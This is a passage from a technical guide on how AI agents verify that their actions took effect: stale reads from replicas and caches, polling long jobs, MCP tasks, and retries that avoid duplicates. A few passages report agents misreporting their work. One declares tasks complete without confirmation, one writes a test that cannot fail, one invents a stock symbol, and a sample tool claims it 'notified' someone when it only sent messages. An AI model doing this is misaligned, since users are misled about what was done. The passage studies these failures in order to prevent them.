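The fixed waits made up 79% of the delay in OSWorld and 75% in Gym-Anything. The researchers built a faster version that drops the waits, prepares pictures in the background, and performs the action and returns the screenshot in a single request. In this version, a click took 28 milliseconds, 25 of which were the pause between pressing and releasing the mouse button. Pressing Escape took 2 milliseconds.

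But the agent took longer overall. They ran GPT-6 Astra at its low setting on 50 OSWorld tasks, five times with each version. Performing actions and returning screenshots took 0.3 seconds per task instead of 12.7, but the total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. The screenshots now came back before the programs had responded, as in the "Save As" example, and the agent sent 8.2 groups of actions per task instead of 5.9. Extra model time and waits that the agent asked for added about 22 seconds per task, more than the 12 or so saved.

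The 9.5-second difference is much larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 2.2 and 3.9 seconds. The scores were almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.4%, so the early screenshots added time but did little or no harm to the results. This result comes from one model at one setting, and a model trained with fast screenshots might learn to wait for the right time. The researchers estimate that a tenth of a second would have been enough for "Save As".

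For now, it makes sense for the harness to do the waiting, because a wasted look uses a whole model call. A harness that checked for the expected element every tenth of a second might avoid both the two-second sleeps and the screenshots taken too early, though the study didn't test one. Any gain would be modest, because even with the fixed waits, the environment took up only 14% of the time per task, and the model took up most of the rest.

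### Submitting a form

Suppose the agent in the online shop has to change the customer's address through the shop's admin website. Her new address is Königstraße 14, 70173 Stuttgart. The agent finds her record through the order number in her message and reads the old address, which is in Cologne. Before it clicks "Save", it writes down what it expects:

- Record: the customer who placed that order.
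- New values: street "Königstraße 14", postcode "70173", city "Stuttgart".
- Unchanged: her name, email address and phone number, which are on the same form.
- Where to look: her record in a new tab, found through the order number again.
- When to look: as soon as the page reports a result, or after ten seconds if it doesn't.

The agent clicks on the street field and types. The screenshot shows a long German street name in the right place, but the accessibility tree gives the value as "Knigstrae 14". The typing tool has dropped the two characters it had no key for. The agent sets the field's value directly, which Anthropic's browser tool allows, and reads every field again, including those below the edge of the screen. (Some pages ignore a value that didn't come from the keyboard, so this doesn't replace the check after saving.)

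It then clicks "Save" once, and waits for either "Address saved" or an error message.

| What the agent finds | Verdict so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An error beside the postcode | False | Correct the postcode and save again |
| "Address saved" | Unknown, but promising | Open the record in a new tab |
| No message, and no save request in the network log | False, most likely because the click missed | Find out what got in the way, such as a pop-up, and click again |
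| No message, and a save request without a reply | Unknown | Open the record in a new tab, and don't click again |

The last two cases look the same on the screen, but the network log can show whether the browser sent the form. If it didn't, clicking again is safe. If it did, the server may already have saved the form.

If the new tab shows the new street, postcode and city, with the name, email address and phone number unchanged, the verdict is true for her record, though the agent still has to check any open shipments. If the tab shows "Knigstrae 14", the save worked but stored the wrong text, and the agent has to correct the street and save again. If it shows the old address in Cologne, the verdict is still unknown, because the website may have returned an old copy or the server may not have finished. The agent should then look again before it uses the form.

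## Reading a record back from caches and replicas

The Cologne address in the new tab may have come from an old copy of the record, which could be in several places. The primary is the copy of a service's data that accepts writes. Replicas are other copies that answer some reads, a cache stores recent answers so the database doesn't have to produce them again, and a search index finds records by their contents. Replicas, caches and search indexes can all return the old address after the primary has stored the new one.

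### How a successful write can look like a failure

Vault, a program from HashiCorp, stores passwords and other secrets. According to HashiCorp's *Eventual consistency in Vault replication*, only one machine in a Vault cluster, the active node, writes to storage. It then sends each change to the other machines. Some of these, called performance standbys, answer reads from their own disks and return the old value until the change arrives. An agent that writes a value and then reads it back can get the old one even if it sends both requests to the same standby, because the standby forwards the write to the active node but answers the read itself. A change copied to a second cluster elsewhere has to reach that cluster's active node and then its standbys, and each step adds delay.

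This delay is the visibility lag, the time between a write taking effect and a given read path showing it. Li (2026) calls it λ in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, where a read at time t reflects only what the service committed before t − λ. Each read path has its own λ. *Consistency Model*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says the copies in its DynamoDB database usually agree within a second, whereas a search tool in Li's simulated services lags by 120 seconds. The timeline below uses invented times of about that size for the address change.

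| Time | Event | Primary | Replica | Cached customer list | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The agent sends the new address | Old | Old | Old | Old |
| 40 ms | The primary stores it | New | Old | Old | Old |
| 60 ms | The agent receives "200 OK" | New | Old | Old | Old |
| 80 ms | The harness reads the record from the replica | New | Old | Old | Old |
| 800 ms | The replica applies the change | New | New | Old | Old |
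| 5 s | The agent opens the customer list | New | New | Old | Old |
| 60 s | The cached list expires | New | New | New | Old |
| 120 s | The index catches up | New | New | New | New |

The reads at 80 milliseconds and 5 seconds both return the old address, although nothing went wrong. A model often takes several seconds to choose its next action, so a short replica lag may end before it reads the record. A harness that reads the record back automatically, or a script that writes and reads in one go, is more likely to get the old value.

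An agent that takes the old address as proof of failure may repeat the write. When Li's agents lost the reply to a write and checked before repeating it, they created duplicates in 13.4% of cases if the read path lagged and 0.8% if it always showed the latest write. A stale read can also mislead an agent that didn't make the write. AWS's *Consistency is the new latency* gives a hypothetical example in which one agent sets a product's stock to 500 units in a database in the United States. A second agent reads a replica in Mumbai that is two seconds behind, finds 0 units and stops the sale.

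### Read-after-write consistency and monotonic reads

A store is eventually consistent if its copies become identical once new writes stop. This definition sets no time limit, and it allows a program to read the store without seeing its own latest write. In *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (1994), Terry, Demers and colleagues defined stronger guarantees for a storage system they were building for mobile computers. They define a session as the sequence of reads and writes that one application performs, and DB(S, t) as the ordered sequence of writes that server S has received by time t.

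Their first guarantee, Read Your Writes, is what most engineers now call read-after-write consistency:

If read R follows write W in a session, and server S performs R at time t, then W ∈ DB(S, t).

Their example is a user who changes his password and then can't log in with it, because the login program has contacted a server that doesn't have the new password yet. Even with the guarantee, a read may return a later value instead of the one the user wrote, if somebody else has changed the same record in between.

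The second guarantee, Monotonic Reads, stops a reader from going back in time:

Monotonic reads guarantees that when a server performs a read, it already has every write that determined the results of earlier reads in the same session, even if other servers performed those reads.

The monotonic reads guarantee means that later reads in a session only use servers that already have the first read's RelevantWrites, the smallest set of writes that determines what that read returned. Without this guarantee, appointments in a shared calendar can appear, vanish and appear again as the program contacts different servers. An agent that has changed an appointment's location from Cologne to Stuttgart might read Stuttgart, look again, find Cologne and conclude that somebody had undone its change.

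Both guarantees cover a single session. In the password example, the session has to last across logouts and restarts. A harness that opens a new connection for every tool call may lose them without getting an error, and a second agent that checks the first one's work may never have had them. In Aurora, another of Amazon's databases, a read at the SESSION level waits for the session's own writes to reach the replica. A read at the GLOBAL level waits until the replica has caught up to the moment the read began, which is what the agent in Mumbai would need.

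Some services also assemble one answer from several stores, so the answer can mix old and new information. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, tested Cognee, a service that stores information for agents to recall later. In one case, it returned a passage placing a person in Seattle alongside a newer entry placing her in San Francisco. At about 20 recalls a second, 199 of 12,010 recalls returned conflicting information like this when updates were spaced out, and 284 of 12,010 did when updates came in a burst.

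Repeating the recall did not reliably help. In 20 runs where the researchers made an update overlap with the first recall, the second recall also returned conflicting evidence every time. They chose the timing to provoke the fault, so these runs don't show how often it would happen in normal use. Two methods worked in all 24,020 recalls. The first was a lock that prevented reads during updates. The second used a number that changed at the start and end of every update, and the reader accepted an answer only if the number was the same before and after reading and no update was in progress. An agent can use the second method on a record with a reliable version number by reading the version, then the parts, then the version again.

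### When the agent reads back a write that the store has lost

The opposite error is harder to notice, because the check returns the value the agent expected. ElastiCache, Amazon's service for keeping data in memory, has a mode with asynchronous writes, in which the primary replies before it has stored the write durably. A read from the primary a few milliseconds later correctly returns the new address. But if the primary then fails, its replacement may be missing up to ten seconds of acknowledged writes, according to AWS's *Consistency*, and the new address could be among them.

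A write-behind cache can mislead an agent in a similar way. It accepts the new address and passes it to the database later, and the database may reject it, perhaps because the postcode breaks a rule. Until the cache drops the entry, a read through the cache still returns the text the agent wrote. A write-through cache avoids this by writing to the database before it updates itself.

The error can occur even when the answers are consistent. Qiu and Chen interrupted some of Cognee's updates after the service replaced its searchable content but before it updated the source record. Recalls could then return complete new content with no contradictions, while the source record still held the old version.

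An agent checking a deletion expects to find nothing, so it can mistake a failed lookup for success. A program that starts a virtual machine on EC2, Amazon's service for renting them, and immediately tries to shut it down may get the error "NotFound", which looks like proof that the machine is gone. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that the machine could still be running. Its identifier may not have reached every part of the system yet, so the program should confirm that the machine is visible before shutting it down.

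In all these cases, the agent needs evidence from the database that is supposed to keep the record, not just from the layer that received the write. If that database can lose recent writes, a second read after the period when a write could be lost is stronger evidence than the first. With ElastiCache's asynchronous writes, that means waiting more than ten seconds.

### Ways to get a current answer

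The most direct remedy is to read from the primary. In Vault, if an administrator has allowed it, a request with the header `X-Vault-Forward: active-node` goes to the active node. HashiCorp recommends this only for selected requests, because the standbys would be pointless if every client did it. The header also doesn't help with reads from a second cluster, because the request goes to that cluster's active node, not the primary cluster's.

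Some databases let the caller request a strongly consistent read instead. DynamoDB's default read may miss a recent write, but a strongly consistent one reflects every write that received a successful response before the read began. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent's write that timed out, because that write never received a successful response. Strongly consistent reads also use more resources. When Amazon introduced them for an earlier database, *Choosing Consistency* (2010) warned that they might be slower, and less available when parts of the network lose contact with each other.

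Databases that spread each write over several copies can achieve the same thing by counting. If there are N copies, a write waits for W of them and a read consults R of them, then every read includes at least one copy with the latest completed write as long as

W + R > N.

Amazon's Keyspaces database keeps data in three zones and completes a write when two of them have stored it. A read that consults two zones therefore includes at least one that stored the latest completed write, while a read that consults only one can return old data.

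Strongly consistent reads aren't available everywhere. DynamoDB offers them for tables but not for global secondary indexes, according to the documentation quoted in *how to set dynamodb read consistency*, a thread on Amazon's help forum. A global secondary index lets a program look up records by another field, such as an email address. Finding the record again through the order number, as advised for catching a wrong-customer error, may therefore rely on a lagging index. The agent can instead use the order number only to find the customer's identifier, which the address change didn't affect, and then fetch the record by that identifier with a strongly consistent read.

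A version token lets the server detect that its own copy is too old. After a write, Vault returns an `X-Vault-Index` header, which identifies the state that includes the write. The client sends this value with its next read. If the machine that handles the read doesn't have that state yet, it returns error code 412 so the client can retry, or forwards the request to the active node if the client has asked for that. Returning 412 puts no extra load on the active node and also works with a second cluster. An agent that receives a 412 still doesn't know the record's current state, but the error is much more useful than an old value that looks current.

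The harness has to save the token and attach it to the read, because the token is lost if a tool passes only the record's contents to the model. The harness should also pass on warnings. For some operations, such as logins, a Vault standby waits up to two seconds for the change to arrive from the active node. If the change doesn't arrive, the standby completes the request anyway and includes a warning in the reply. If a service has no tokens but numbers the versions of each record, the agent can compare the versions itself. If the version it reads is lower than the one its write produced, it is looking at an old copy.

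Bypassing a cache helps when the database behind it is current. DAX is a cache for DynamoDB, and AWS's *DAX* explains that a strongly consistent read passes through it. DAX doesn't store the result, so the next ordinary read may still return the old entry. DAX also stores single records separately from search results. An update sent through DAX refreshes the single record, but AWS's *Configuring your DAX cluster* warns that saved search results don't reflect the update until their time limit expires. After a change of address, an agent could therefore read the new address on the customer's page and the old one in a list, both from the same cache.

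Caches can also store the fact that a record doesn't exist. If an agent checks that a customer has no record and then creates one, a later read may return the saved "not found", especially if the new record went to the database without passing through the cache.

Waiting is the last resort, and it works best when the service promises a maximum lag. Terry (2013), in *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball*, calls this promise bounded staleness, which means that a read reflects every write made more than some time T earlier. AWS's "usually within a second" sets no such maximum. A harness could use Vault's estimate of its current lag to choose a waiting time, but the estimate comes from comparing clocks and can be badly wrong if they disagree.

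### A bounded re-read

The following procedure combines these remedies. It assumes that the service acknowledged the write and that, before writing, the agent noted the old values and the version, if there is one.

1. Read the record by its identifier, using the most reliable path available: the primary, a strongly consistent read, or a version token.
2. If the new values are there, and they come from the database that keeps the record, return true.
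3. If the old values are there and the read is certain to include the write, return false.
4. If the old values are there without that certainty, or the read fails, wait and read again. Double the wait each time.
5. If the values are neither the old nor the new ones, stop and find out why. The service may have altered the text, or another person may have edited the record after the agent did. The postcondition is false, but that doesn't justify writing again.
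6. At the time limit, return false only if the service guarantees a maximum lag and the last read came after it. Otherwise, return unknown.

If the write timed out, an old value never justifies false, however reliable the read, because the request may still be in progress.

Suppose the agent can see the shop's customer records only through a search page with a documented lag of up to 120 seconds. The schedule below starts with a two-second wait.

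| Read | Wait before it | Time since "200 OK" | Verdict if the old address is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 s | Unknown |
| 2 | 2 s | 2 s | Unknown |
| 3 | 4 s | 6 s | Unknown |
| 4 | 8 s | 14 s | Unknown |
| 5 | 16 s | 30 s | Unknown |
| 6 | 32 s | 62 s | Unknown |
| 7 | 64 s | 126 s | False if 120 s is a guaranteed maximum, otherwise unknown |

The procedure returns true as soon as a read shows the new address. After n waits that start at d seconds and double each time, d(2ⁿ − 1) seconds have passed, so six waits starting at two seconds take 2 × 63 = 126 seconds. Reading every two seconds over the same period would take 64 reads instead of seven. But with doubling waits, if the index catches up just after the sixth read, the agent doesn't find out until the seventh, about a minute later.

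AWS recommends a similar pattern for EC2, with waits that start at a couple of seconds and increase to a few minutes. It also advises programs to keep waiting between commands after a read has returned the right answer. That makes sense in a store without monotonic reads, since the next command may reach a copy that is still behind. A verdict of true therefore means that the write took effect, but the shop's shipping software may still read the old address a second later.

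It is better if the harness runs this loop instead of the model. The model then gets one result, and the outdated readings stay out of its context, the text it works from. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) compares that context to a cache, because an observation in it can become outdated when the outside state changes. The paper's system, Concord, doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on an outdated observation, so it is safer if the agent never sees a reading known to be unreliable.

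If the agent's verdict is wrong and it writes again, a conditional write limits the damage. In DynamoDB, such a write can require that the record's version is still the one the agent read. If somebody has changed the record since, DynamoDB returns an error, and the agent has to read again before deciding what to do.

### A test of checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, discussed earlier for its effect on duplicate welcome messages, is a simpler version of this idea. Each tool has a verifier, a read-only function that returns true, false or unknown. It can query the database directly, poll a service until the state settles, or have a language model interpret text. When the reply to an action is ambiguous, the wrapper waits, runs the verifier, and repeats the action only if the verifier returns false.

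The researchers allowed only one retry in their published algorithm. As a side effect, the wrapper reports failure without checking again if the verifier returns unknown. This avoids a dangerous repeat of the write, but unlike the schedule above, it doesn't wait out a lag, so the wrapper may report a successful write to the agent as a failure.

They tested the wrapper on the welcome-message task and on a second task, in which the agent updated an invoice row and created a matching record. The comparison agent retried without checking. The simulated faults also included conflicts with other writers. Between the lowest and highest fault levels, the probability of a timeout rose from 5% to 35%, and that of a delayed read from 5% to 25%. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total.

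| Task | Fault level | Success: retry only / wrapper | Duplicate effects: retry only / wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% / 100% | 20% / 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% / 100% | 44% / 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% / 100% | 72% / 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% / 100% | 32% / 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% / 96% | 52% / 16% | 0.0157 |
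| Invoice | High | 96% / 100% | 76% / 20% | 0.0002 |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in every row. The paper calls the reduction significant in all settings, but its p-values for the customer task at the low and medium levels are above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 25 runs per cell, these p-values are weak evidence that the wrapper had no effect there, but the paper's claim is still too strong.

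At the highest fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded in 100% of customer runs, but 20% of those runs left duplicate effects. The published postcondition for that task covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages, so a second message wouldn't violate it.

A separate run on the customer task compared three versions. Retrying without checking gave about 58% success and 42% duplicates, checking and never retrying gave about 80% success and 20% duplicates, and checking before a retry gave about 72% success and 28% duplicates. The version that never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, which suggests that most of the benefit came from checking before acting again. It is harder to tell from the main comparison how much checking alone helped, because the wrapper also sent idempotency keys (identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated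 request), while the comparison agent was prompted to leave them out.

These results come from one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks with hand-written verifiers. A stronger model might check without a wrapper and gain less from one, and a live service might lag in ways the simulator didn't include. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper can't prevent errors when the verifier itself reads outdated data. Outdated reads may explain some of the remaining duplicates. A verifier that repeated its reads until a known lag had passed might have prevented them, but the experiments didn't include one.

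## Confirming effects that take time or happen elsewhere

Rereading a record works when the effect has happened and the agent is only waiting for a copy to catch up. But many actions have barely begun when the agent gets its reply. A deployment, which puts new software on the machines that serve users, can run for ten minutes. A bank transfer can take a day or more, and an email ends up in a mailbox that the agent can't open. For these actions, the agent needs to determine how far the work has progressed and whether it can see the last stage.

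### Accepted, started, finished and effective

A job is accepted when the service takes on the request, and started when the work begins. It is finished when the service has done its part, and effective when the change the user wanted is in place. HTTP has a separate success code for the first stage, "202 Accepted", but a service that returns it may never do the work.

Suppose the shop's shipping software failed to copy a new address into an open order, and the parcel went to the customer's old home in Cologne. The agent deploys a repaired version of the software, refunds her €40 by bank transfer, and emails her about the refund.

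| Stage | Deployment | Bank transfer | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The deployment service returns a job identifier | The bank returns a payment reference | The mail provider returns a message identifier |
| Started | The log shows the first steps | The bank lists the payment as pending | The provider's log shows a delivery attempt |
| Finished | The status endpoint reports success | The bank has debited the shop's account | The customer's mail server has accepted the message |
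| Effective | The new version is handling orders correctly | The money is in her account | She has read it |

The agent can usually observe all four stages of the deployment. The status endpoint, a URL that returns a job's current state, shows when the deployment service has completed its steps. But if several machines serve the shop, some may still be running the old version, so the agent should check the version on each one. It can then change a test customer's address and see whether the change reaches an open shipment. The log is most useful when something goes wrong, because it shows which step failed.

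The agent can see only the shop's side of the transfer. A debit shows that the money left, but only the customer or her bank can confirm that it reached her account. If she has closed the account, the money normally comes back as a separate credit, perhaps days later, so the agent should look for that credit as well as the debit. If the money went to somebody else's account, it may not come back at all, so the agent also has to compare the account number on the payment with the one the customer supplied.

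Email gives the agent the least evidence about whether its action worked. If a server sends back a bounce message reporting a permanent error, that is strong evidence that it couldn't deliver the email. Not receiving a bounce message is only weak evidence that the email reached the customer's inbox, because a mail server may keep trying for days, and the customer's server may accept the message and file it as spam. Tracking images, which are meant to show when somebody opens an email, are also unreliable because some mail programs load them automatically. A reply from the customer is much better evidence that the email arrived.

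A tool's reply can hide the difference between a message being sent and being received. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) gives sample code for a tool that creates a work ticket, then sends the person responsible a chat message and an email. The tool reports that it "notified" that person, although the code has only handed over the two messages. An agent that reads this reply should tell its user only that the messages were sent.

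### Job identifiers and tasks

Rodrigues and Vas advise developers not to make an agent wait on a single open call for work that takes more than a few seconds, because the client may give up before the call returns. Their alternative is the standard interface for long jobs:

1. The service accepts the request and immediately returns a job identifier.
2. The harness saves the identifier.
3. The agent or the harness asks for the job's status at intervals, which is called polling.
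4. Polling stops when the job reaches a terminal state, meaning one that won't change, or when a deadline passes.
5. The agent checks the effect itself.

If the deadline passes first, the verdict is unknown, since the job may still be in progress.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024, now has its own version of this interface. In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added "tasks" as an experimental feature. In the 28 July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) moved tasks out of the core standard and into an official extension. Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, the proposal for the move, explains that an extension can change in response to real use without waiting for a new version of the core. The plan is to return tasks to the core once they are stable and widely adopted.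 The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, lists video conversion, audio transcription and database migration among the jobs suited to tasks.

Under the extension, the client (the part of the harness that talks to the tool's server) declares that it supports tasks, and the server decides for each call whether to return a normal result or a task. A task has an identifier, a status, a suggested polling interval and a lifetime. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* forbids the server from returning the identifier until a status request for it would work, so the client avoids the lag that can make a newly created record look missing.

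There are five statuses, and none of them settles whether the action had its intended effect.

| Status | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is still processing the call | Keep polling |
| `input_required` | The server is waiting for an answer from the client | Answer, then keep polling |
| `completed` | The call returned a result, which may be an error | Read the result, then check the effect |
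| `failed` | The call ended in a protocol error, or the task outlived its lifetime | Check the effect, since some of the work may be done |
| `cancelled` | The call ended before completion | Check for partial effects |

The `completed` status is the easiest to misread. It includes tool calls whose result carries the flag `isError: true`, because the extension reserves `failed` for errors in the protocol itself. A harness that passes only the status to the model would report some failed actions as successes. The status also describes only the tool call, so if the tool hands a deployment to another service and returns, the task is `completed` even though the service has only accepted the deployment.

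An agent that waits only for `completed` or `failed` can also get stuck on `input_required`. After the client sends an answer, the server may acknowledge it but still show the old status for a while, so the client should keep track of which questions it has answered to avoid answering them twice.

An acknowledgement also doesn't show that a task was cancelled. The server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may still end as `completed`. The extension allows a client to stop tracking the task as soon as it has requested cancellation. That is reasonable for a weather lookup, but an agent that tried to cancel a refund needs to check whether the money was sent.

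### Polling, callbacks and progress notifications

A service can send a message when the job ends instead of waiting for the next poll. This message is a callback, which developers often call a webhook when it arrives as a web request. A progress notification is a message sent during the job, such as "step 3 of 8".

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | Works after a crash or restart, as long as the harness saved the identifier | Most requests find nothing new, and the agent learns of completion late |
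| Callback | Arrives soon after the job ends, with no wasted requests | Needs a receiver that is still running, and the message can get lost or arrive twice |
| Progress notification | Shows that the job is still moving | Says nothing about whether the final effect will be right |

A callback works best as a signal for the harness to read the job's status from the service, which also protects it against forged messages. The harness should keep polling slowly in case the callback never comes. MCP's extension supports this combination. A client can subscribe to particular tasks, and each notification contains what a poll would have returned at that moment. Servers don't have to offer notifications, so a client can't rely on them alone.

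MCP has had progress notifications since its first version in November 2024, but the extension doesn't support them for tasks. A server can put a short description of its progress in the task's status message instead. Progress reports help an agent decide whether to extend a deadline, since a deployment that has moved from step 3 to step 6 is probably slow rather than stuck.

### A polling schedule for a ten-minute job

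The earlier schedule for rereading a record uses growing waits, which suit a delay of unknown length. The length of a deployment is easier to predict, so a different schedule works better. The table compares six schedules for a job that normally takes about ten minutes. The second column gives the number of checks if the job ends after 601 seconds, just too late for a check at ten minutes to catch it. The last column gives the longest possible delay in noticing the end of a job that takes between 9 and 11 minutes.

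| Schedule | Checks | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 121 | 5 s |
| Every 30 seconds | 21 | 30 s |
| Every 60 seconds | 11 | 60 s |
| 10 seconds, then double each wait | 6 | 640 s |
| 10 seconds, then double each wait up to 60 seconds | 12 | 60 s |
| 8 minutes, then every 30 seconds | 6 | 30 s |

Doubling the wait without a limit performs badly here, because the delay in noticing that a job has ended can be as long as the job itself. The checks come 10, 30, 70, 150, 310, 630 and 1,270 seconds after the start. If the job ends at 631 seconds, the agent doesn't notice for almost 11 minutes.

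If the agent waits eight minutes before its first check, it needs few checks and learns of a normal finish quickly. But if the deployment fails after 20 seconds, the agent doesn't find out for more than seven minutes. One extra check after 30 seconds would catch many early failures, such as those caused by a wrong file name or a missing permission.

These numbers matter most when the model does the polling, because each check then takes at least one model call. Suppose the model has 30,000 tokens of context. Checking every 30 seconds takes 21 calls, which process about 630,000 input tokens in total, although providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. If the harness polls and calls the model only at the end, the model processes those 30,000 tokens once. The harness can also check every five seconds, so that the model gets the result within five seconds. The service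 then receives 121 requests, but the model is still called only once. That is five fewer calls than the best schedule for a model that polls for itself. The harness should still follow the service's suggested interval, since a service may limit clients that poll too often.

The model can do other work while a tool call runs. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncFC, a layer in the harness that starts a tool call and immediately gives the model a placeholder for its result. The model can use the placeholder in later calls. When the real result is ready, the harness inserts it between two of the model's turns. If the model can't continue without the result, it can ask to wait. AsyncFC made a coding agent 1.40 times as fast on a set of real software bugs and a web search agent 1.26 times as fast, without retraining any model.

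A placeholder is even weaker evidence than an acknowledgement, because the tool may not have started. By default, AsyncFC runs tool calls one at a time in the order the model made them, so a read-back can't run before the write it is meant to check. If developers label which data each tool reads and writes, the harness runs unrelated calls at the same time, but a wrong label could let a read-back run too early. If a call fails, the harness cancels the calls that depend on it and tells the model which call failed and which ones it cancelled. A failure that arrives after the model's last turn starts a new turn, so the agent can correct its report.

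### How agents handle late results

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents handle late results. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) delays the results of ordinary tool calls. Agents get two or three unrelated tasks at once, such as buying shares and creating a folder. Each call first returns a message that the function is still running, and the result comes in a later turn, so the agent can work on another task while it waits. A run succeeds only if the agent makes the right calls and reaches the right final state in every task.

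The researchers tested 19 models on 712 combinations of tasks. GPT-4.1 did best, with 38.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32.4%, GPT-4o with 31.7% and GPT-5 with 31.3%. Llama 3.1 8B managed 1.3%. Doing several tasks at once is hard even without delays, so these scores don't show the effect of the delay alone. For four models, the paper also gives results without a delay. Combining its figures for two and three tasks gives this comparison:

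| Model | Success without delay | Success with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Three of the models lost more than half of their successes, while the strongest lost about a fifth. All four models are now old, and current ones may lose less. Delaying results by two turns usually lowered success rates further (GPT-4.1 fell to 26.4%), but Qwen-Max improved from 25.6% to 30.8%.

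Weaker models often continued a task before the result they needed had arrived. One agent asked for the stock symbol of a company called Alpha Tech. Instead of waiting for the answer, "ALPH", it made up the symbol "ATGL" and looked up its price. Other agents forgot one of their tasks or used a tool that belonged to a different task. Shi and colleagues describe these errors without counting them, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

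The benchmark doesn't test whether agents confirm their final action. In a run that the paper presents as correct, the agent orders 20 shares, receives a message that the function is still being executed, and declares all tasks complete without learning whether the order went through. The scoring compares the agent's calls and the resulting state with a reference solution, so an agent that stops once its request is accepted still gets full marks.

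In the second benchmark, the late results are reports from subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of its work. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks, three times in each of two conditions. The main agent either received all the reports together after every subagent had stopped, or kept working while the reports arrived one by one. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

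The average success rate fell from 29.7% to 26.0% when the reports arrived one by one. The drops ranged from 1.0 percentage point for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 6.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Any single drop could be partly due to chance, because the subagents redid their work in each run, but all nine agents did worse. Eight of the nine also used more tokens.

Zeng and colleagues also scored how each main agent responded to one report, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the score depended on the outcome and half on whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept valid work, avoided forbidden changes and repeated the relevant checks. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 45.1. Across all agents, the lowest averages were 8.6 for a duplicate report and 12.2 for a subagent that had failed. These averages were low partly because agents that ended the run before the report arrived scored zero.

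The result for duplicates suggests a risk in using callbacks, since a callback can arrive twice. A harness can avoid this by discarding a second message about the same job and state before the model sees it.

The researchers examined 106 runs for errors and found that the most common problem was unreliable verification. One agent wrote a test that printed "FAIL" when something was wrong but didn't return an error. Another gave its final answer before a subagent had handed over a set of plans the task required. This ended the run and shut down the subagent, so the plans never arrived.

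Late reports can also be out of date. In one task, a subagent reported that a security fix had passed its tests, but another subagent had rewritten the repository since the tests ran. The main agent ran its own test on the current version. Comparing the version named in a report with the current one quickly shows whether a late result still applies. Telling three agents to rebuild their whole plan after every report raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and took 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls.

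### When the session ends first

The agent in the shop may finish its session within minutes, long before the refund reaches the customer. Before it stops, it should make sure the job doesn't depend on its session, as the subagent's plans did. It should then save a record outside the model's context, where a later session or a person can find it.

| What to record | Example for the refund |
|---|---|
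| Job identifier | The bank's payment reference, and the account in which to look it up |
| Expected state | One debit of €40 to the account number the customer supplied, and no returned payment |
| Time to look | In two working days for the debit, and a week later for a return |
| Who will look | A scheduled agent session, or the shop's bookkeeper if that session doesn't run |

An agent has to check on a job before the service deletes its record of it. An MCP server may discard a task once its lifetime has passed, and the lifetimes in the extension's examples are one minute and one hour. If the status may be gone by the time the agent looks, the agent's own record should include another place to find the effect, such as the shop's bank statement.

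The agent's report to the user should state the last stage it observed: "The bank has accepted the refund. I haven't confirmed that it arrived." In the later session, the agent should start by looking up the payment reference. If it finds only the original instruction to refund the customer, it may send the money again.

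## Retrying an uncertain action without doing it twice

An agent can also pay twice within a single session if a payment request times out and the agent decides to send it again.

Suppose the shop's agent sends a request to charge a customer's card €60 for a new order and gets no reply within 30 seconds. If the payment service never received the request, the agent has to send it again or the shop won't get its money. If the service charged the card but its reply was lost, a second request charges the customer twice. As in Wang's example of a lost reply, the agent sees the same timeout either way. Restoring the connection doesn't resolve this uncertainty, according to *Advanced error handling*, a guide for developers from the payment company Stripe.

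### What may have happened

A lost request and a lost reply aren't the only possibilities.

| What happened | What the agent sees | Result of sending the request again |
|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | Timeout | One charge, as intended |
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | Timeout | Two charges |
| The request is still in progress and takes effect later (a late commit) | Timeout | Two charges, once the first one lands |
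| The service finished only part of a batch | Timeout | The finished part happens twice |
| The network delivered the request twice (redelivery) | Success | The agent has no reason to resend, but there are already two charges |

An agent that checks the system again before retrying can see whether a charge went through when the reply was lost, and how much of a batch was completed. But the check finds nothing while a request is still in progress, and the agent has no reason to check when the same request is delivered to it again.

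After some failures, it is clear that the action didn't happen. Leach notes in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article on Stripe's blog, that a client can safely retry if it never managed to connect. Retrying is usually safe too when a service refuses a request because the client has sent too many, since the service rejects the request before acting on it. But when a service returns "500", the web's general code for a server error, Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as undetermined, because the operation may have had effects before the error occurred.

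### Repeating an action only to check it

An agent can also create a duplicate when nothing has gone wrong, by running an action again to see whether it worked. Coding agents are prone to this because rerunning a test is normally a good habit.

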